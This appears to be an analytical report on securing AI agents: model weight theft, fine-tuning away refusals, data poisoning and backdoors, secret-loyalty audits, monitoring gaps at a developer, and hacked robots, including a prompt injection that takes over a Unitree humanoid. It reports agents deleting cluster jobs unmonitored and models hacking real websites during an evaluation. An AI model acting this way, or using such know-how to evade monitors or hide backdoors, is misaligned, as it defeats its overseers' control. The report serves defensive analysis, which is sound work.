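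These are the chances of getting closer to the weights, not of stealing them. An attack counts as a success even if several more steps remain. Suppose a theft takes three such steps, each independent of the others. With an 80% chance at each step, the state would complete all three about half the time, while the amateur, with a 20% chance, would do so less than 1% of the time. The state would be four times as likely as the amateur to complete any one step, but 64 times as likely to complete the whole theft.

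The figures also assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security. A leading AI developer should be harder to attack. However, each score describes a single operation, and a developer may face many. As with repeated hijacking attempts, this raises the chance that at least one succeeds, though by less if the attackers all try the same blocked method.

The scores are expert judgement. No one has measured any of this by running thousands of attempts and counting, as researchers do for hijacking. RAND describes the scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion and not a mathematical average, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there was evidence that someone had done it. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed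 about states. The worked example comes from the AI-specific category, where most of them agreed that they were very unsure.

The scores may now be too low. RAND warned that states probably have methods that outside experts have never heard of, and that a state which has already built its hacking tools can reuse them at little extra cost. The scores also date from 2024. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, noted that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face by themselves. A criminal gang with such agents may be able to do things that RAND's experts thought only a state could do. Defenders can use the same agents to find and fix flaws, but they have to fix nearly all of them.

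The levels are most useful for ruling attackers in or out. They can't provide a probability of theft for the coming year, because that depends on how many operations attackers launch against a developer, and states keep their numbers secret. RAND estimates that the leading state agencies can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, and it would be surprising if none targeted the most valuable AI models.

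### Where the leading companies stand

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, that a few might have had some SL4 measures, and that others were far behind. She stressed that the companies do not publish this information.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two unnamed people and adds that Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3. The rating is close to Thiergart's guess from 19 months earlier,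 but the companies may still have improved, since both figures are rough and SL3 is much harder to complete than to begin.

A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and its own disloyal employees. A company just short of SL3 has some gap that one of these could use. So if the companies are below SL3, news reports were too generous in presenting the rating as meaning that the companies can handle criminals but not states.

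Anthropic's own documents suggest where its protection may fall short. Its best models have "ASL-3" protection, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3 but belongs to Anthropic's separate scale of AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists the attackers that ASL-3 does not cover: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-like resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights, and RAND's SL3 does cover insiders.

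In the weight-security appendix of the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic keeps the same limits and states that no leading developer, itself included, can yet withstand the excluded attackers. Its admission about its own security is better evidence than the anonymous ratings, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence because it can't inspect their defences.

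Insider theft has already happened. Thiergart recalled that an engineer at Google took more than 500 documents about chip design. Documents like these are easier to take than model weights. An employee can also memorise a valuable research idea that is only a few lines of code, but not terabytes of weights.

One of Anthropic's ten listed controls limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which slows theft because the weights are so large. In an invented example, two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours to leave through a connection of one gigabit per second, perhaps overnight while few people were watching. At ten megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than 18 days, giving the security team that long to notice it. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought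 they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hinder legitimate work.

Other controls deal with stolen passwords and lone insiders. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Staff with special privileges must log in again every hour, and the system rejects their commands from unapproved networks, so a stolen password is of little use on a thief's own computer. These measures are sensible, but outsiders can't judge how complete they are. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten controls in the August report without saying which six.

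OpenAI has published less, though the Financial Times described some of its measures in July 2025. According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of the article, the company kept much of its technology on computers cut off from other networks, blocked internet connections unless they were specifically approved, and used fingerprint scans for some rooms. It also limited who knew about new projects. Staff working on o1 had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared space. In response to the December report, OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

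Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, because it is adding computing capacity from many providers, some with weaker security than others, and because attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as other ways of copying a model's abilities get harder. Someone who wants those abilities without the safeguards can try "distillation", which means collecting many of the model's answers through the ordinary service and training another model to imitate them. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. Anthropic now rewrites some of its model's visible reasoning to make imitation harder, and it checks customers more strictly.

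### Why so few thefts are known

RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of a leading model leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the public found out because the weights appeared online. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the December 2026 report, notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

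This record is reassuring about thieves who are likely to reveal a theft, but not about those who would hide it. A vandal or a disgruntled employee might publish the weights, and an extortionist would threaten to. An intelligence service would keep the theft secret, because publicity would give its rivals the model and prompt the victim to fix the weakness it had exploited. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted added that the great majority of the top state operations they knew about never became public.

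The effect can be put in numbers. Let p be the chance one would have given to a theft before looking at the record, and d the chance that a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the chance that a theft took place is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Assume that p is 20%. For a thief who would probably publish the weights, d might be 90%, and the silence would lower the chance of a past theft from 20% to about 2%. For an intelligence service, d might be 10%, and the chance would fall only to about 18%. These inputs are guesses, but at any plausible value of d for a secretive state, the silence is not strong evidence against a past theft.

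The lack of public reports of theft isn't evidence that one has occurred, either. Some commentators treat it as almost certain that states have already infiltrated the leading companies. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calls it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American AI developers, and cites their long record of stealing from technology firms. That supports a high estimate of attempts, but the public record can't establish how many succeeded.

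### Could any developer keep out a state?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at an answer. It is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, whose contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and have methods years ahead of public knowledge. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips.

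Its central idea is to assume that other defences will fail. The developer disconnects its research network from the outside world. Within that network, the weights sit in "enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and digitally signed programs can run. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing connection makes it too slow to carry the weights away, even if an attacker has taken over every computer inside. Data too large for this connection has to leave on encrypted disks.

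This conflicts with how developers work. Training a model across several data centres requires them to exchange large amounts of data, and the draft concedes that such training may be infeasible under its limits. It also leaves two other problems unsolved: private companies may not be able to vet employees well enough without the government's help, and nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming training data for hidden attacks.

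Isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model, because customers need to reach it over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues reply that SL5 is mainly for a developer whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. Most of the model's value would then come from work inside the company, so the developer would lose less by cutting off customers. This is a reasonable answer for an internal research agent, but it does little to protect the weights of an agent that millions of people use every day, unless someone builds hardware that can answer customers without ever exposing the weights. RAND has called for such hardware to be developed.

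People disagree most about how much security measures would slow research. Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting employees' access could slow model development. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps a few dozen, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart wants SL5 but rejects the usual government methods for reaching it. In her view, security clearances take too long, many of the best engineers are not US citizens, and strict secrecy between teams would reduce productivity too much.

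To get around the trade-off, Nevo, an author of the RAND study, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government develop the tools and facilities now and decide later whether to use them. Having the option would not slow anyone down. Small pilot sites would come first and would run models but not train them. Full-scale secure data centres, which the government would own, would cost tens of billions of dollars. The argument for preparing is persuasive, but the plan only postpones the question of speed, because a developer that adopts SL5 will still have to work under its restrictions.

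Anthropic has begun to test how those restrictions would affect its work. In May 2026, it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and was running real work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes lacked matching physical security, so they are a better test of how inconvenient SL5 would be than of how well it would prevent theft. The company has also postponed a training run while it strengthens its defences.

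The sceptics' best argument is about timing. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, at least a year before the task force's target. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research. The weights may therefore be most worth stealing while nobody can fully protect them.

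Even so, a developer benefits from improving its security without reaching SL5. Each improvement excludes some attackers and forces the rest to use more resources, and a state can run only a limited number of top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND listed measures that companies could complete within a year, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and setting up programmes against insider threats. Most of these belong to SL3. If Rosen is right, OpenAI and Anthropic had still not fully reached SL3 two and a half years later, and the reason can't be that it was technically impossible.

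Opponents of regulation argue that companies already have strong reasons to protect their most valuable property, a view Arnold summarises and rejects. Nevo replies that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft but the whole cost of preventing it, and that it falls behind if its competitors don't spend as much. Anthropic's behaviour fits this account. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security at roughly SL4 for every developer whose models can automate AI research or stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, but the company will not promise to meet that standard alone.

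## How hard is it to reprogram a captured agent, and would anyone notice?

Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals quickly and cheaply. Secretly altering an agent that its owner still uses is harder, but the owner would probably not discover the change by questioning the agent.

Theft and sabotage are different dangers and need to be measured differently. A thief who retrains a private copy doesn't care whether the change is visible, so the risk of theft depends on what it costs to remove the safeguards compared with building the same abilities from scratch. If removal cost nearly as much as building, there would be little point in stealing the model. If it costs a thousandth as much, the safeguards hardly protect against theft. A saboteur needs the change to survive the owner's later training and stay hidden until it is useful, so the risk of sabotage depends on how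 long an alteration lasts and how likely the owner is to detect it.

### Removing refusals

A model learns to refuse late in its training. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text (pretraining), which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it further on a much smaller set of examples (fine-tuning), including some that show it declining harmful requests. Fine-tuning mostly leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 description of the result as a "wrapper" around abilities that haven't changed. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model again so that it stops refusing.

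In 2023, Qi and colleagues were among the first to show that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples was enough to suppress its refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless material could weaken them too. A company that fine-tunes an agent for customer service may therefore remove some of its safeguards by accident.

Researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards resist tampering. They usually measure resistance in steps, each one a small adjustment of the weights. According to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), inventors often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted several hundred.

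One reason for the gap is that an attack can fail when the tester chooses poor settings. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack. They tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 openly available models, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. A program scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

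These results count only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 10% or less. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but had lost so much ability that they would be of little use to a thief. The 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (individual weights). Hossain and colleagues also tested models with 32 and 70 billion.

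### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove, and the model still has the underlying knowledge afterward, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning it. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The stricter of their two filters discarded every document that contained several suspicious keywords, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and even the more elaborate filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

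O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by retraining the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a retraining run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. With two chips, an attacker could finish in an afternoon. The estimate assumes the attacker has suitable text, which might be hard to collect, and knows how to fine-tune a model.

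Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities almost unchanged. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. Retraining the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79.

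Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo if training also actively suppresses what the model knows about it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this using medical documents as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Each ordinary training step makes a model slightly better at predicting some text. *DETER* filtered out the medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary steps, added one that made the model worse at predicting some of them. It then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model to the level of an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, this took about 100,000 tokens after filtering alone, roughly the length of a novel. With the added suppression, it took 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. With unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training, it took only about one and a half times as many as with filtering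 alone.

| Model and missing knowledge | Protection | Retraining that restored it | Share of original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters; biological threats | Filtering | Up to 305 million tokens | About 0.06% |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters; viral proteins | Filtering | At most 1.3 billion tokens | About 0.4% |
| Language model, 1 billion parameters; medicine | Filtering | 0.10 million tokens | About 0.0005% |
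| Language model, 1 billion parameters; medicine | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million tokens | About 0.01% |

The shares can't be used to rank the methods, because each team used its own test for whether the knowledge had been restored, but all of them are well under 1%. If the 0.06% share applied to GPT-4, which cost $78 million to train by RAND's figure, an attacker could restore the missing knowledge for about $43,000. Nobody has tested this on a model of that size, and there is some reason to expect a higher price. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery cost more for larger models, and in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the advantage of suppression over filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

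Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, reports that removing individual words and phrases works better than removing whole documents. But Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument, because it removes text about a subject and not the abilities that make a model dangerous, and they advise against relying on it alone. An agent's ability to break into computers comes largely from its programming skill, which a developer can't filter out and still have a good coding agent.

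Agents can also look up information that their training left out. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the missing information, and the models then answered questions about it well. Adding another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. The researchers point out that someone who can find such passages could also read them without the model's help. That argument is reasonable for simple facts but weaker for an agent that can use what it finds to carry out a long task.

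So these safeguards would do little to stop a capable thief. They may stop an amateur who downloads a model and doesn't know how to retrain it, but a group that can steal weights from a leading developer can almost certainly retrain the model too.

### When the weights are public

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can capture the model by downloading them. One recent example is Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that the American company Reflection AI built for coding and agent work. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The 88.9% figure covers only the model as published, not copies that someone has retrained.

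O'Brien and colleagues give good reasons to publish weights anyway, such as transparency, research and a wider distribution of power. Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so without open weights most researchers could study such models only on terms set by a handful of companies. All the tampering experiments above required access to weights, and many used models that companies had published. Open models are especially important in biology. Maiwald and colleagues note that developers there typically release the specialised models that are speeding up biotechnology.

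The main argument against publication is that, like theft, it is permanent. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can correct only the next version. As with theft, the added risk depends on what the best open models can already do. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the best open models lag the best closed ones by only several months. Once an ability exists, refusing to publish a model therefore delays wider access to that ability only briefly, unless developers of open models also hold some models back.

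### Planting a hidden behaviour

A saboteur doesn't always need access to the weights, as the backdoor in DeepSeek's R1 showed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier work showing that poisoning web-scale training data is practical at modest cost.

In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of various sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, even though larger models train on more text and the poison makes up a smaller share of it. In a collection of 100 million documents, 250 is one in 400,000. An attacker who can plant 250 documents therefore doesn't need to plant more when the developer doubles its training data.

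The number does not apply to every kind of hidden behaviour. A simple backdoor links a fixed trigger, such as an unusual phrase, to a fixed response. Lamerton and Roger installed one with fewer than 1,000 training examples, and it worked almost every time. Getting models to serve one person's interests in varied conversations took them far more training. It is therefore much easier for a saboteur to make an agent leak a file on command than to make it exercise judgement on someone else's behalf.

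Once a backdoor is in place, further training may not remove it. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, and that training the model against attacks meant to provoke bad behaviour could even teach it to hide the backdoor better. An owner who doesn't know the trigger never sees the hidden behaviour, so ordinary training doesn't penalise it. Refusals are much easier to remove because a thief can see them and train against them.

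How an owner could detect tampering depends on when it happened. If someone changes the weights after the owner receives them, the owner can detect even a tiny change by comparing the file with a clean copy. If the original training data was poisoned, no clean copy of the weights exists, so the owner has to look for the problem in the training data, in the agent's behaviour or inside the model.

### Looking for a secret loyalty

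Lamerton and Roger tested how well auditors could find a hidden behaviour by talking to a model. They took three versions of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and made each secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician, each model was meant to encourage the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it was meant to behave like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger, and at most 1% of similar conversations about a different politician.

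The auditors used five techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of an answer for it to complete. They tried each technique 30 times per model, varying how much they knew beforehand. They never found the secret loyalty when they knew only that the model might have one, or when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it but not whom it served. Once they knew the politician's name, the techniques' success rates ranged from zero to 17%. Without the name, an automated auditing agent could not reliably tell the altered models from normal ones either.

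An owner rarely knows whom a saboteur works for, so a clean result from an audit like this is weak evidence that an agent is clean. The audits were small, however, using only ten different prompts for each technique. Auditors who can examine a model's internal activity may do better. Lamerton and Roger describe an earlier exercise in which such methods uncovered hidden objectives that direct questioning never revealed. Simple detectors have also found backdoors like those Hubinger and colleagues built, but it is unclear whether they would work on a model trained to evade them. A company that rents an agent over the internet can't use these methods, because it doesn't have the model's weights.

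Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate samples of 100 training conversations by how worrying they were. It picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it became less accurate as their share fell.

Finding 250 documents in 100 million is much harder. A random sample of 100 would have about a one in 4,000 chance of containing any of them. A developer could screen everything, as O'Brien and colleagues did at a small fraction of the cost of training, but O'Brien and colleagues knew what subject they were looking for. If a screening program caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the rest, somebody would have to find the 250 among 100,000 false alarms. The developer could instead discard everything flagged and lose little training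 data, but this works only if the program recognises the poison.

### Is deliberate sabotage a low risk?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that the risk from "engineered misalignment" in its models is low. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that misalignment counts as engineered if a person or an AI causes it on purpose, including by poisoning data. Anthropic argues that its training process makes it difficult to insert a capable backdoor without detection, and that hardly anyone would be motivated to cause a catastrophe this way. It therefore limits the rest of its misalignment analysis to problems that arise by themselves.

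Reprogramming an agent to carry out complicated sabotage is hard. Lamerton and Roger needed tens of thousands of exposures to poisoned examples to produce a fairly narrow loyalty, and their models were much smaller than Anthropic's. A hidden goal that could guide a capable agent through a long plan would presumably be even harder to install. The work of Souly and Hubinger suggests that simple backdoors are not hard to install.

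It is more doubtful that Anthropic would detect an attempt. It runs automated monitors on its staff's use of its models, but ai.rud.is reports large gaps. The more thorough monitor checks 25% of potentially impactful actions from common coding tools and only 0.2% of most other tool-use traffic. Human reviewers look at about 50 cases a week. In one incident, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone, an obvious sign that a saboteur would try not to leave.

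thezvi mentions a larger oversight. During one evaluation, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI had prompted it to review its records. These were failures to spot misbehaving agents, not human saboteurs, so they are indirect evidence. But Anthropic also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for insider threats and suspicious training data, which suggests that it can't yet do this fully.

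The claim also fits poorly with Anthropic's admission that it can't protect its weights from sophisticated insiders or determined states, the attackers best able to sabotage a model. Altering weights is different from copying them and might be easier to catch. But if Anthropic can't promise to keep these attackers away from its weights, it needs strong evidence that they couldn't tamper with its training either, and the public evidence isn't that strong.

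thezvi objects to the argument about motive because a saboteur may introduce a flaw without intending the catastrophe it causes. For example, someone might plant a backdoor to spy on a competitor and end up with an agent that behaves dangerously in situations nobody foresaw. Self-interest can also be a reason for sabotage. Lamerton and Roger argue that well-resourced actors have growing incentives to influence AI systems covertly as governments and developers use these systems for important work. A political leader or an intelligence service would value an agent's secret loyalty because it would serve their interests.

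thezvi nevertheless guesses that the claim is correct for now, and that is reasonable for catastrophes. A saboteur would need access, considerable skill and a motive, and the altered model would have to be capable enough to do enormous damage. But "low" has no precise definition here. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In August the company raised its broader misalignment rating to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, not to any new evidence about saboteurs. Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". As thezvi points out, that can't be right for the total if engineered misalignment alone is a "low" risk.

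Anthropic's rating also covers only catastrophic harm. A backdoor that sends a company's contracts to a competitor would not count, however likely it was. A business therefore can't use the rating to tell whether somebody has tampered with its purchasing agent.

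## What changes when the agent has a body that can be seized?

Someone who seizes an agent's body can work on it for as long as they like, out of the owner's sight. They can open the case, read the storage and install different software. What they find may also help them take over other robots of the same model.

### What possession adds

A developer that suspects an intruder on its servers can close accounts and block connections. The owner of a drone that has come down in hostile territory can do little to the drone itself, which may be out of contact. The owner can still set its servers to reject the drone's credentials, if it does so before the captor uses them. But if other drones accept the captured drone's radio key without checking with a server, the owner has to update every one of them.

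Reading the data on a captured machine can take very little skill. The Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, has a USB mode that gives direct access to its storage without a password. According to *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), anyone with a cable and a publicly available tool can copy everything on it, including credentials, keys and control programs. An attacker can also write to the storage, and so install a backdoor underneath the robot's Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and cloud protections.

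After someone seizes a robot, its legitimate owner has no way to verify its software. Comparing the software with a clean copy requires a trustworthy computer to read it. If the attacker controls the robot's computer, that computer can present the clean version for inspection while running the altered one. An owner who gets a robot back after a theft, a repair or a night in someone else's warehouse may therefore be safer replacing its computer than inspecting it.

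Seizing a robot doesn't guarantee access to the data on it. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes encryption on Unitree's G1 humanoid that depends on the individual robot's hardware, and that researchers could not break even with physical access to the robot. A state might still break it, given enough time and equipment. A useful assessment therefore compares how long a captor would need with how long the data stays valuable, which may be a day for a patrol route or a year for a model's weights.

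More autonomy makes a machine harder to stop by jamming but more valuable to capture. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's drones and ground robots, and calls for machines that can plan a route and find a target without it. Such a machine has to carry its models and its mission plan on board, where a captor can get at them.

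### The Unitree cases

Most of the public evidence about hacked robots concerns robots made by Unitree, one of the largest makers of commercial robots. In three of the four main cases, the attacker doesn't need to touch the robot.

The first became public in September 2025 under the name UniPwn. An owner sets up a Unitree robot's Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that several models accepted these messages from anyone who encrypted the word "unitree" with a key built into the robots, and that one of the researchers, Andreas Makris, had already published the keys. An attacker could send a command in place of the network name, and the robot would run it with full control of the system. An infected robot could then find and infect others within Bluetooth range. Makris warned that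 an attacker could also block firmware updates, so the owner couldn't install a fix.

Makris and his colleague Kevin Finisterre contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they published the flaw, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

The second case involved the robot's own language model. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress hacker conference in December 2025, researchers took over a Unitree humanoid with a single spoken or typed sentence. This prompt injection let them get from the language model to full control of the robot's computer. A separate flaw in Unitree's cloud service extended the attack to any Unitree robot with an internet connection. A dependable repair would be to give the part of the robot that holds conversations no way to run commands as an administrator.

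The third flaw, CVE-2026-1442, is in how Unitree protects firmware updates. The company encrypts them, but an attacker can obtain the key material and alter an update so that the robot accepts it as genuine. According to NIST's vulnerability database, the flaw appears to affect every model that Unitree offered in late February 2026, but there was no publicly documented way to get an altered update onto a robot without the owner's knowledge. That is reassuring for a robot in a locked laboratory, but much less so for one that a thief, a reseller or a repair shop has had unsupervised access to.

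In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take over the Unitree G1 robot from nearby. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes the steps. The attacker requests an encrypted copy of the robot's secret key over Bluetooth. Only Unitree's cloud service can decrypt the key, but it did so for any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. The attacker then uses the key to make the robot join his own Wi-Fi network, and exploits two programming errors to take over the computer that runs its motors, camera and speaker. From there he could replace the robot's onboard AI models or switch off its collision detection. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (Хакер, 2026), a Russian report, notes that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots but tested the spread from one robot to another on only two, in the same room.

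Unitree handled this report much better. It added the ownership check before Laflamme published, paid him a reward and earned his praise. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that new firmware from September 1 should block the attack, although Laflamme had not checked it. The cloud repair is not enough by itself because, according to Хакер, an attacker who already has a robot's key or gets into its owner's account doesn't need the cloud flaw. Anyone who collected keys before the repair may still be able to use them on robots without the new firmware.

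These cases don't establish that Unitree's robots are the least secure on the market. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot-security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on them because they are available and affordable. Manufacturers differ in security, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) calls Boston Dynamics' Spot a widely accepted benchmark. But military customers don't necessarily get better protection. Modern Robotics describes three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces. One lets anybody on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in, and another lets an attacker lock out the real operator. The official advisory lists no fix.

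### How much of the fleet does one machine expose?

Fleet-wide exposure is the number of other machines an attacker can take over after succeeding with one. It should be a separate criterion because the risk to a single machine can look the same whether the exposure is large or small.

Suppose a company owns 100 robots, and each has a 1% chance of being seized in a given year. If every robot has its own keys and the attacks are independent, the company should expect to lose one robot a year and will almost never lose them all. If the robots instead share a flaw, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone exploits it in all of them at once, the expected loss is still one robot a year, but the company now has a 1% chance each year of losing all 100.

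A shared secret is worse than either. If a captor can read a key from any one robot and use it to control the rest, the fleet is safe only as long as nobody captures any of them. The chance that somebody captures at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

| What the 100 robots have in common | Expected number lost in a year | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing an attacker can use | 1 | Practically zero |
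| A flaw with a 1% chance of being exploited everywhere | 1 | 1% |
| A key that a captor can read from any one robot | About 63 | About 63% |

Something close to the shared-secret case occurred in Shark's robot vacuums. A researcher bought two, extracted the digital certificate that one of them used to connect to Amazon's cloud, and used it to control the other. On models with a camera, he could watch the live picture. Modern Robotics reports that the certificate's permissions covered other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region. In one region, he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in 24 hours, and about 674,000 of those devices sent a reply linked to the command feature. An attacker would have needed to buy only one vacuum to get such a certificate. The researcher did not try to control vacuums he didn't own, and there is no public evidence that criminals did.

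Shared software has a similar effect. INCIBE, Spain's national cyber security agency, records in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same codebase, which is why UniPwn affected both humanoids and robot dogs. Software agents built on the same model are exposed in the same way.

A shared cloud service also helps the defender. Shark fixed its vulnerability for every customer by changing its cloud service, with no action needed from owners. A flaw in the robot's own firmware remains until somebody updates each machine, including those in storage or in countries with poor internet access. A buyer should therefore ask how quickly the maker can repair the whole fleet, as well as what the machines share.

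How far an infection spreads between robots depends on how closely they work together. If each infected robot infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. A warehouse with dozens of G1s side by side could lose most of them, while a university with only one has no others to infect. Nobody has published a test on the scale of that warehouse. Owners can reduce the danger cheaply, and Mayoral-Vilches advises them to switch off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. Even a failed outbreak could be expensive, because an owner who finds one infected robot has to suspect the rest. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes a hypothetical munitions factory that has to withdraw all 100 of its robots at once and loses weeks of production.

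In a new public database of robot flaws, 897 of the 1,134 records that its compilers assessed described flaws that can be attacked over a network or from nearby, and only 8 described flaws that require touching the hardware. This is good evidence that owners should worry about wireless connections first, but weak evidence about seizure, because a captor can use the remote flaws too. Researchers also have less reason to report that someone who opens a robot can read an unprotected chip.

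### The drone that Iran captured

In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret US surveillance drone, apparently intact. The US military had admitted that operators lost control of a drone near the Iranian border, and US sources confirmed the capture. How Iran got it is still disputed.

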